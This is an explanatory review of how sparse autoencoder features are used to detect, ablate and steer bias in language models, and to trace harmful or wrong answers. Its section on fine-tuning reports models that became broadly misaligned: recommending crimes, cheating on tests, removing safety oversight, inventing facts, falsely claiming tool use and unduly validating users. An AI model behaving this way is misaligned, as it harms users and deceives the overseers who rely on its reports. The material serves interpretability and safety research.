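The task suited the method because the researchers had picked conditions that strongly activated the feature, and the model had to choose a race itself. They also replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, so the missing reconstruction error may have contributed to the change. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks, but spread out and mixed with clinical concepts in realistic ones.

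### Does a race feature show that race decided the answer?

A doctor using the larger model might see the African-American feature fire on a note about possible fibroids. The feature would fire whether or not race affected the answer, because the note says that the patient is African-American. The doctor would be right to suspect that race affected the answer, but all the race features together accounted for only about a tenth of the measured effect. In the smaller model's pain task, the same signal might lead a doctor to suspect discrimination against Black patients when the model in fact favoured them.

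A feature that fires on both a group and a stigma is reasonable evidence that the model represents them in related ways, and steering shows that the feature can affect an answer. But showing that race decided a given answer requires a swap test, to see whether the answer changes with race, and then an ablation at the feature's natural strength, to see whether the change depends on the feature. Ahsan and Wallace ran both tests and averaged the results over each task, which is why their negative result is informative.

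Even a feature selected for its link to a stereotype may not promote that stereotype. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable booking a cab by phone. When the text gives no evidence either way, "grandfather" is the stereotyped answer. They kept the features whose activations differed most between the two possible answers. Of the 139 labelled Llama Scope features, 123 matched the social category being tested.

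They then removed features one at a time and measured bias on a separate benchmark. Some removals reduced bias and others increased it. For stereotypes about disability, removing features made Llama-3.1-8B more biased on average with one set of SAEs, but had almost no effect with another. Removing features made Gemma 2 9B less biased.

With Llama Scope, 9.6% of the combinations of feature and type of bias showed a statistically significant reduction in bias. The figure was between 1.8% and 4.3% for the other three sets of SAEs, and chance alone would produce about 2.5% at the usual significance threshold. Many of the labelled features were for pronouns, family roles or body size, so they may simply represent the groups. For example, a feature that distinguishes "grandfather" from "grandson" could just represent old age.

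### Religion and violence

In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) looked for associations between religions and violence in five models. They wrote short sentences about five religions, such as "This is the Quran" or "This is a church", and others about violence, with words such as "terrorist" and "extremist". They used Neuronpedia to find the 20 most active features for each sentence, then counted how many of each religion's features also appeared for the sentences about violence. They expressed each count as an index, with the model's average across the five religions set to 100.

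As a second measure, they searched the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features for 12 crime-related keywords:

| Model | Features shared with violence: Islam | Other religions | Index for Islam | Texts with crime words: Islam | Highest other religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 36–37 | 117 | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 17 | 122 | 2.98% | 2.77% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat) | 28 | 24–27 | 110 | 3.46% | 2.65% |
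| GPT-2 Small | 42 | 35–38 | 113 | 6.88% | 7.13% (Hinduism) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10–11 | 109 | 3.23% | 4.44% (Hinduism) |

Islam had the highest index in every model, which is the best evidence for an association. The differences are small, though, and in Llama, Islam leads Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism by only one feature. Most of the overlap is probably unrelated to religion. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the other four religions shares exactly 17 features with the violent sentences, and many of these may be general features for short statements that begin "This is". The paper also gives 18 distinct features for all the religious sentences together in that model but 22 shared between Islam and violence, which is hard to reconcile.

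The results for crime words are less consistent. Hinduism scores highest in two models, and Buddhism also scores slightly higher than Islam in Llama. Words such as "terrorist" often appear near "Islam" in news reports, so a model could learn the association without treating Muslims worse. Simbeck and Mahran did not test the models' answers or change any features, so their results concern what the models represent and do not establish whether this affects the models' decisions.

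### Looking for bias without a test set

BiasLens is a method that compares concepts inside the model, so nobody has to write a set of test questions. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, start with a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female". For each concept, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 150 sentences about the concept.
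2. At every layer, a probe learns to distinguish the model's activation vectors for these sentences from those for random text. The probe's weights give a direction for the concept.
3. The researchers run a neutral prompt and push the vector along that direction at each layer until the probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
4. An SAE encodes the final layer's vector with and without this push. The difference between the two feature lists, after scaling each to a standard length, represents the concept.

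If t, r₁ and r₂ are the resulting vectors for the target and the two references, the bias score is

|cos(t, r₁) − cos(t, r₂)|.

For example, if "doctor" had a similarity of 0.40 to "male" and 0.30 to "female", the score would be 0.10. The score drops the sign, so it does not show which group the association favours.

To validate the method, the researchers compared BiasLens scores with established bias measures. One measure was how much a model's accuracy in judging the sentiment of reviews varied by subject, such as food or service. The rank correlation was 0.94 for both Gemma 2 models and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are based on only six concepts, and the subject of a restaurant review is very different from race or gender. For Llama, the correlations with two other fairness measures were −0.94 and −0.71, so higher BiasLens scores were associated with less measured bias. A separate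 test of gender and occupations gave correlations of 0.42 to 0.79 with one established measure and 0.15 to 0.49 with another.

On medical concepts in Gemma 2 2B, BiasLens gave scores of 0.06 to 0.12 for male versus female, but only 0.001 to 0.03 for white versus Black. Ahsan and Wallace found racial gaps in the chat version's clinical answers, even though the low race scores might suggest that the model makes few racial associations in medicine. The two studies are not directly comparable, because BiasLens tested broad concepts such as pain and cancer, while Ahsan and Wallace tested particular decisions. The words "white" and "black" may also be poor references because they are colours too. BiasLens could help researchers choose which associations to test, but a low score does not show that a model's decisions are fair.

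### False alarms

Some associations between groups and medical conditions are correct. Northeastern University notes that cystic fibrosis is more common among people of Northern European descent, so a feature representing that ancestry could reasonably fire on a note about the disease.

Ahsan and colleagues show how strongly a medical condition alone can convey gender. They took the MLP activations for the word "prostate" from one layer of the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct, amplified them, and inserted them while the model generated fictional patients with conditions it usually assigned to women. Every patient became male. The same change turned "she" into "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing. A maleness feature that fires on "prostate cancer" would therefore be unsurprising and would not be evidence of unfairness.

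A model can exaggerate a real association. About 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, but Ahsan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 made 97% of its invented patients with the disease female. A feature list cannot show this exaggeration, because it contains neither the true rate nor the rate in the model's answers.

A model can also represent an attribute without using it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) studied two neural networks that grade spoken English tests. In the network that receives audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, but moving the activation vector along the gender direction had almost no effect on the grade.

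### Missed bias

The mortgage study is a clear example of an SAE failing to reveal racial information in a model. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference between the activation vectors for the Black-name and white-name versions of each application. They then added 40 times this average to the middle layers for 32 white-name applications that the model had approved, and almost all became denials. Because the added change was 40 times larger than the natural one, this result shows only what the racial information could do. The researchers also brought out its effect without altering the model's internals, by having another model search for instructions that would produce biased decisions without mentioning race. Under the most effective instruction, which was to judge "social credibility" partly from names and regional markers, the model approved 37.6% of white-name applications and 10.0%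 of Black-name ones.

They searched four layers with Gemma Scope 2 SAEs of about 16,000 features, but the features that differed most between the two groups had no recognisable connection to race. They suggest that information about race is spread over many features or that the SAEs were too narrow. The information may also lie in the reconstruction error, since the average difference between the groups was only about 1% of the size of the vectors.

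Other work suggests that race is harder to locate than gender. In OLMo, Ahsan and colleagues could change an invented patient's gender by altering a single layer. This was less effective for race, and altering up to 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better. An SAE attached to one layer might therefore capture only part of the information about race.

An SAE can hide an influence that is visible without it. Labroo and colleagues measured how closely the direction for a speaker's first language matched the direction that raised the grade. A score of 1 means that the language has no influence, and lower scores mean that it raises the grade. In one layer of the text-based grader, Dutch scored 0.52, but it scored 0.92 when the researchers derived its direction from SAE features. Dutch speakers had earned higher marks from human examiners, so the original result does not prove unfairness, but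 an auditor who used only the SAE would have had little reason to investigate. Labroo and colleagues recommend training SAEs to preserve the information that affects the grade, because ordinary training rewards only accurate reconstruction.

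## Does removing the suspect features remove the bias?

If a model's bias depends on certain features, removing them should reduce it. Ahsan and Wallace found that ablating features had little effect on most of their clinical questions. Other researchers have reported larger effects, and their experiments also show that a bias can shrink even when the suspect features did not cause it, and persist even when they did.

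### A classifier that learned gender instead of profession

Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) and tested it on a classifier that they had deliberately made biased. It read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could get every answer right from gender alone. The researchers then did the following:

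1. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activation vectors for these biographies.
2. They used attribution to find the features that most affected its accuracy on the same data. There were 67.
3. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to the person's profession. They rejected 55 features, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
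4. They set those 55 features to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the 55 features still off.

They tested each version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The third column below shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

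| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. Removing the features narrowed the gap, with accuracies of about 92% and 85% respectively. Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. As a control, removing 55 randomly chosen features left overall accuracy at 61.8%.

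People also chose well which features to remove. When Marks and colleagues instead used the balanced data to find the 55 features with the most influence on gender, overall accuracy was the same but the worst-performing group did less well.

In larger models, the removed features seem to carry information about the profession too. Yin, Wei and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). Removing the features raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 77.1%, and retraining then raised it to 96.0%. Two simpler methods did almost as well. A probe that uses a few SAE features reached 95.0%, and a classifier whose only input is how closely a text matches a list of concepts reached 94.7%.

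### Is the biography test too easy?

Critics object that someone could pass this test just by removing features for single words, since words like "she" and "Mr" reveal a person's gender. Ten of the 55 features belong to the SAE for the model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. Removing only those ten gives an accuracy of 85.6%, slightly better than the 84% from removing the other 45. Passing the test doesn't require an SAE, either. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a classifier gives 93.7% at an early layer and 86.5% at the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

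One reply is that deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem and which words reveal it, whereas SHIFT only requires a person to recognise an irrelevant feature when they see it. That would be an advantage, but this experiment hardly tests it, because the researchers created the bias themselves and knew what to look for. The critics accept that SHIFT may work but want a harder test, such as separating what is correct from what merely pleases the user.

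The biographies have nevertheless become a common test of SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores SAEs with an automated version of SHIFT. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the human judgements with measurements on balanced data, although SHIFT was meant to make such data unnecessary. A high score on either version may show only that an SAE has good features for words like "she".

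### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

It is useful for a model to identify "Ming" as probably an Asian name, but there is no good reason for it to assign a race to "janitor". Shan and Mueller tested whether ablation could remove the stereotype and keep the useful knowledge. They gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each name by race or gender, and each profession by race, gender or level of education. Education differs from the other two because many jobs require a degree.

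They measured bias in the profession labels with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c)),

where P(c) is the share of the model's answers that give label c, and R(c) is the share in a reference distribution. A score of zero means that the two match. The reference was an even split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education.

In each layer, Shan and Mueller removed either the 100 features with the largest attributions or the 100 whose activations correlated most strongly with the labels. For race and gender, the table shows the effect of removing features that they had selected on the name task:

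| Bias measured | Selection method | KL before | KL after | Change | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Attribution | 0.910 | 0.599 | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race | Correlation | 0.910 | 1.125 | +23.6% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Gender | Attribution | 0.686 | 0.644 | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender | Correlation | 0.686 | 0.656 | −4.4% | 87.3% → 87.5% |
| Education | Attribution | 1.692 | 2.969 | +75.5% | not measured |
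| Education | Correlation | 1.692 | 1.172 | −30.7% | not measured |

Attribution worked well for racial bias on average but had little effect on gender bias. Racial bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

For education, removing the attribution features made the model default to "Bachelor" in almost every case, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". Before the removal, the model gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always gave them a bachelor's. For counsellors, the share with a bachelor's rose from 25% to 86%. These features apparently helped the model distinguish between professions.

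Removing the correlation features improved the education score but made the answers about lawyers less accurate. Before the ablation, the model assigned every lawyer a doctoral degree. Afterwards, it assigned 29% of them only a bachelor's, although American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level professional degree.

### What did the ablation remove?

Removing features that seem unrelated to race reduced racial bias. The features with the highest attributions fire on dates and numbers, programming syntax and technical terms. Someone choosing features by their labels, as in SHIFT, would probably have kept them. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal and technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups.

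The features may instead have helped the model follow the prompt's strict format, which required dashes and exactly eight lines. Two results support this. When the prompt asked for the label before the word, every race ablation increased racial bias and made the model worse at recognising names. Removing attribution features also raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, and by 70.5% for features selected on the task of assigning genders to professions. The most successful race ablation, though, raised it by only 3.4%.

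The model could still recognise the race of names after the ablation, which is also surprising because Shan and Mueller had selected these features for their influence on that task. They conclude that stereotypes and recognition use independent mechanisms, but other features may instead have taken over the recognition task. The ablation is good evidence that these features affected the stereotyped answers, but it does not show why.

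A test on ordinary sentences gives more convincing evidence for gender. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation, as when a nurse is referred to as "he". Removing the attribution features raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. The overall scores imply that accuracy on the other 480 barely changed, from about 83% to 82%, so the improvement was specific to sentences that contradict a stereotype.

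However, the choice of features hardly mattered on Winogender. Removing the correlation features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to 78.6%, and removing only the features that appeared in both sets raised it to 78.3%. Without a comparison with randomly chosen features, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right features.

The method has also had mixed results in other models. In Gemma-2-2B, removing attribution features reduced gender bias by about 24% but racial bias by less than 4%. For Llama, Shan and Mueller found that the available SAEs gave attributions that were zero or too small to use.

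### An early attempt to steer bias

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic researchers adjusted 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the effect on bias and general knowledge. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on knowledge questions. Beyond that range, accuracy fell steeply, and at some settings the model became unusable.

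Within the usable range, raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. Similarly, raising a feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-immigration answers 21.6% more often, while a feature about immigration changed that rate by only 3.9%.

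Raising either the "Neutrality and Impartiality" feature or the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature was more useful, and tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, the second feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. In limited tests on political questions, changing the prompt was about as precise as steering.

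Raising a feature can reduce bias even if the feature's absence didn't cause it. For example, a general push towards balanced answers could offset a stereotype without removing its cause. Lowering a feature to −5 also differs from ablating it, because steering subtracts the feature's direction even on tokens where the feature is inactive. Anthropic's researchers applied steering to the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

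### Hiring decisions

A method that does not use SAE features reduces bias most consistently. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

These instructions worked with simple prompts, and the racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2 percentage points in the four open models tested. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture taken from its careers page. When the details described Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants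 over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

To remove the bias from the open models, they calculated a race direction and a gender direction in each layer. Each direction is the difference between the average activation vectors for two groups, such as texts about Black and white people, rescaled and given a length of 1. They took these texts from a separate set of invented scenarios. If u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the method changes every activation vector v to

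v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the vectors for one group have an average position of 1 along the race direction, and those for the other group average 3. The method sets every vector's position along that direction to the midpoint, 2, and leaves its components at right angles to the direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for both directions at every token and layer. Setting the position to zero instead, as ordinary ablation does, badly damaged Gemma 3.

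The gaps usually shrank to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

They also used removal to test whether the models had inferred race from details other than names. They took the names off the CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or from a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, perhaps because they had inferred race or because of the colleges' prestige or academic focus. Removing the race and gender directions greatly reduced the gap. The directions came from different texts with explicit signs of race and gender, so this is good evidence that the models had inferred race, though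 the race direction could also include traits that the models associate with race.

### When removal confirms a diagnosis, and when it doesn't

A smaller gap between groups is not enough to confirm that the suspect features caused the bias. Suppose a hiring model selects 60% of one group and 50% of another for interviews, and an ablation cuts both rates by 90%, to 6% and 5%. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 1, but the first group is still 20% more likely to get an interview. Karvonen and Marks checked for this problem and found that their method changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points in settings where the models had shown no bias.

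There is strong evidence that the suspect features contribute to the bias if removing them shrinks the gap on matched texts and leaves other answers much the same, while removing an equal number of random features does not shrink the gap. The features' labels still need separate testing. SHIFT passed the random-feature check, and its features had plausible labels. Shan and Mueller's race ablation also reduced the bias, but the labels did not make clear why.

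A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. In the biography experiment, removing the 45 features outside the embeddings left accuracy on the worst group at 58.5%, because the features for individual words were still active. Anyone who tested only those 45 would have underestimated how much the classifier relied on gender.

The features may also capture too little of what the model represents. Ahsan and Wallace removed a few race features from one to five layers, while Karvonen and Marks changed a whole direction in every layer, including any part an SAE would have missed. The studies used different models and tasks, so this may not be why their results differ. But after an SAE ablation fails, removing the full direction is a sensible next test. If that closes the gap, the model probably relied on race, and the chosen features missed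 most of the information it used.

If the gap remains after both tests, the model may represent race in a form that neither method removes. The swap test has already shown that race affects the decision, so this result is evidence only against the claim that the removed features caused the gap.

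## Can features locate the cause of a harmful or wrong answer?

Debugging a model with features usually follows this sequence:

1. Collect answers that went wrong, and successes that match them as closely as possible. These could be good answers to the same prompts from the same model or from an earlier version of it.
2. Find the features whose activations or attributions differ between the two groups.
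3. Steer or ablate those features and measure how often the failure occurs.
4. Trace the features that pass this test to something a developer can change, such as a set of training examples.

The second step almost always produces candidates, because any two groups of texts differ in many ways. The later steps have worked best on models that misbehaved across many subjects after brief training. Individual factual errors have been harder to explain.

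### Training on bad advice

Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on bad answers in one subject can make it give harmful answers in others. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The fine-tuned model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Betley and colleagues had earlier found the same effect after training on insecure code, and named it emergent misalignment.

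In the full study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts about other topics. A second model counted the responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers caused significant misalignment, and the correct answers did not.

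To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers ran it on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and encoded both sets of vectors with the base-model SAE described earlier. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and selected the ten that most increased misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

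The strongest of the ten features fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. It also fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that ask the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice.

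"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people while learning to predict text. One way for it to fit the fine-tuning data is to strengthen a character who gives bad advice, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects. Consistent with this explanation, another model, o3-mini, sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

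Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is better evidence about the cause, because the feature had become more active in those models. According to OpenAI, subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

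The feature therefore explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's mix of behaviours.

### From the feature to the training data

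The researchers then varied the share of bad answers in the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. A developer who tracked this feature during training could therefore have noticed a problem that the misalignment score did not show.

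GPT-4o was also trained on 6,000 programming solutions that cheated on tests, for example by skipping them. The resulting model scored zero for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to remove safety oversight, invent facts about events after its training, and claim to have used tools it did not have.

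This kind of alarm requires knowing which feature to watch. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. Someone reading those 100 labels might have noticed them, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could establish which features mattered without already knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

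Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This retraining did not use the SAE, so a developer who suspected the data could have fixed the model without it. The features provided a plausible explanation of why bad code led to malicious answers, and an earlier warning.

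The researchers acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and another model could detect it reliably. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misalignment was probably among the largest changes inside the model. A company's normal training after the base model is longer and changes many things at once.

*MoRFI* (2026) studies whether teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it hallucinate. It compares a series of fine-tuned models instead of a single before-and-after pair, and looks for features that rise or fall steadily as the fine-tuning conditions change. Such features are less likely to be accidents of one training run, but researchers still need to intervene on them to show that they affect the answers.

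### Features that weakened

A search for features that became more active after fine-tuning will miss any whose decline contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Of the ten that best restored good behaviour when strengthened, seven concern explanations, advice or answers to questions. The others include features for sad news and for quotations in official announcements.

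The feature whose activation fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the most effective at correcting the models' behaviour. It activates on instructional web pages, and most strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Raising it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Raising the other nine features also corrected behaviour, but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

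Lowering many of these features in the original model did little to make it misaligned, even though they were among the best for repairing a misaligned model. Steering the toxic persona feature could both cause misalignment and repair it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

That interpretation fits the results, but a successful repair does not show that the feature's absence caused the problem. The same limitation applies to the neutrality features in Claude. A stricter test would restore the feature only to its level before fine-tuning and measure how much misalignment disappeared.

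### Comparing two answers from the same model

Developers often have no well-behaved version of a model to compare it with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use one model and prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each prompt, they collect a good and a bad completion, then estimate how much each feature favoured the bad one.

Let aₜ be the activation vector of prompt token t, ā the average vector over many prompts, and dᵢ the direction of feature i. Let gₜ(C) be the gradient of the loss on completion C with respect to aₜ, where a lower loss means that the completion is more probable. The attribution is

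δᵢₜ(C) = −(gₜ(C) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ).

They subtract the attribution for the good completion and average the result over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs:

Δᵢ = mean[δᵢₜ(C) − δᵢₜ(C′)].

The prompt comes before the completion, so aₜ is the same for both and only the gradient changes. For each token, the difference simplifies to

δᵢₜ(C) − δᵢₜ(C′) = ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ) × ((gₜ(C′) − gₜ(C)) · dᵢ).

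Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average on one token, and the gradient along its direction is −0.3 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. If the gradient were the same for both completions, the difference would be zero.

The attribution difference estimates which features in the model's representation of the prompt made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. Comparing activations on the prompt would not show this, because they are identical whichever answer follows. The attribution difference cannot explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion, since that depends partly on random sampling. It also omits features that first become active partway through the answer.

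Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs. For each model, they chose the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and also chose 100 by an older method, which compares the misaligned model's activations with those of a separate, well-behaved model.

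They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Compared with the activation-difference list, the attribution list in both cases contained more features that could reduce the bad behaviour in the misaligned model or produce it in the well-behaved one, and the average effect was larger. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many features unrelated to the failure.

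The same feature ranked first on both attribution lists. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The words it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as political argument, and the steered answers as provocative and aggressive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature, which fits the steered answers better than the texts that activate it.

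A shared cause is surprising, because malice and excessive agreement seem like different faults. The feature may make any answer more extreme, and graders may penalise extreme answers under either definition. The 53% and 40% figures come from raising the feature in well-behaved models, so they do not measure how much it contributed to the original bad answers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the method shares the limits of attribution described earlier: it relies on a linear approximation and works best on completions the model itself wrote.

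### Does the model recognise the name?

Some false answers arise because a model has no information about a person or thing and answers anyway. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

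They then scored each feature by the difference between how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature that fired on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find general features, they compared each feature's lowest score across the four categories and chose the feature with the highest. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature fires on the correct versions.

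The known-name and unknown-name features came from SAEs for the base model, but they also affected the chat model's willingness to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model invented facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

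The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, so these results mainly show what the features can do. A better test removed the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the chat model normally uses this direction when it refuses.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, later attention heads usually move information from the last token of the name to the position where the answer begins. Raising the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for names the model knew. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* relates this to a result from Anthropic, in which features for known names suppressed a default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If other models work the same way, a familiar name could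 suppress the refusal even when the model remembers too little to answer correctly.

Recognising a name is therefore different from knowing the answer. For the second question, Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals and compared correct with incorrect answers from an earlier Gemma chat model. The feature that best predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.73, fires on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". The researchers did not test whether it caused the errors.

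Unknown names also tend to have unusual spellings, so a feature that seems to detect unknown names might be responding to the spelling. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured this problem in a Polish language model, using the spread of activations instead of SAE features. The number of tokens in a name alone distinguished invented athletes from known ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. But the activation measure also separated known athletes from real, obscure ones almost perfectly (0.97 to 1.00), so rare spellings explain only part of the difference.

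In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe scored 0.89, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering with that feature did not improve the model's judgement about when to refuse.

Removing 200 of the top features at once had a large effect, far greater than removing 200 random ones. But Vicentino found that on names classed as known to the model, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The features clearly influenced the answers, but removing them led to more fabrication. The low starting accuracy also suggests that many of these names should not have been classed as known.

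### A marker of failure that did not cause it

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a feature that predicts failure without causing it. They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task that Makelov and colleagues also used. The model got 239 of 300 prompts right (79.7%).

An SAE with 24,576 features encoded each prompt at layer 8, and the activations were averaged over the last three tokens. After a strict correction for multiple testing, 146 features differed significantly between the failures and the successes. The feature with the largest standardised difference was about 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes, and its Neuronpedia label concerned cryptographic keys.

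The feature was detecting the word "keys". Each of the 300 prompts mentioned one of eight objects, and 45 mentioned "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature fired on 42 failures and three successes, exactly matching the results for the keys prompts. The choice of tokens made this likely, because the last three tokens of a sentence ending "gave the keys to" include "keys".

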